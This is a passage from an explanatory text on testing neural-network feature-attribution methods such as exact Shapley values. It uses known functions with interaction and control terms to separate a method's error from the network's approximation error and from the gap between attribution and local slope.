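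The model with an interaction tests whether a program computes the method it is named after. It can't show which method is better, since each has its own correct answer. The product x₁x₂ would not distinguish the methods because both split it equally. The term 2x₃ is a control. Since x₃ doesn't interact with the other features, both methods must give x₃ an attribution of exactly 2.

Feng and colleagues' two functions can be used to train the network. An exact Shapley value with a fixed baseline needs the network's output for only 2⁵ = 32 subsets of features when there are five features, and 256 when there are eight. The tester can then separate the method's error from the network's. Take the term x₂³ in the additive function, with a baseline of 0.5 and an input of 1.5. The known function gives x₂ an attribution of 3.375 − 0.125 = 3.25. Suppose the exact calculation on the network gives 3.10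 and the method being tested gives 3.00. The method is off by 0.10, and the other 0.15 arises because the network didn't learn the function perfectly.

Another useful test is to change a feature slightly and compare the new output with what the attribution would predict. In the known function, the attribution of 3.25 for a deviation of 1 suggests that the output will rise by 3.25 per unit, but the slope of x₂³ at 1.5 is 6.75. A test report should give this discrepancy separately from the method's error, because computing the attribution more accurately would not reduce it.
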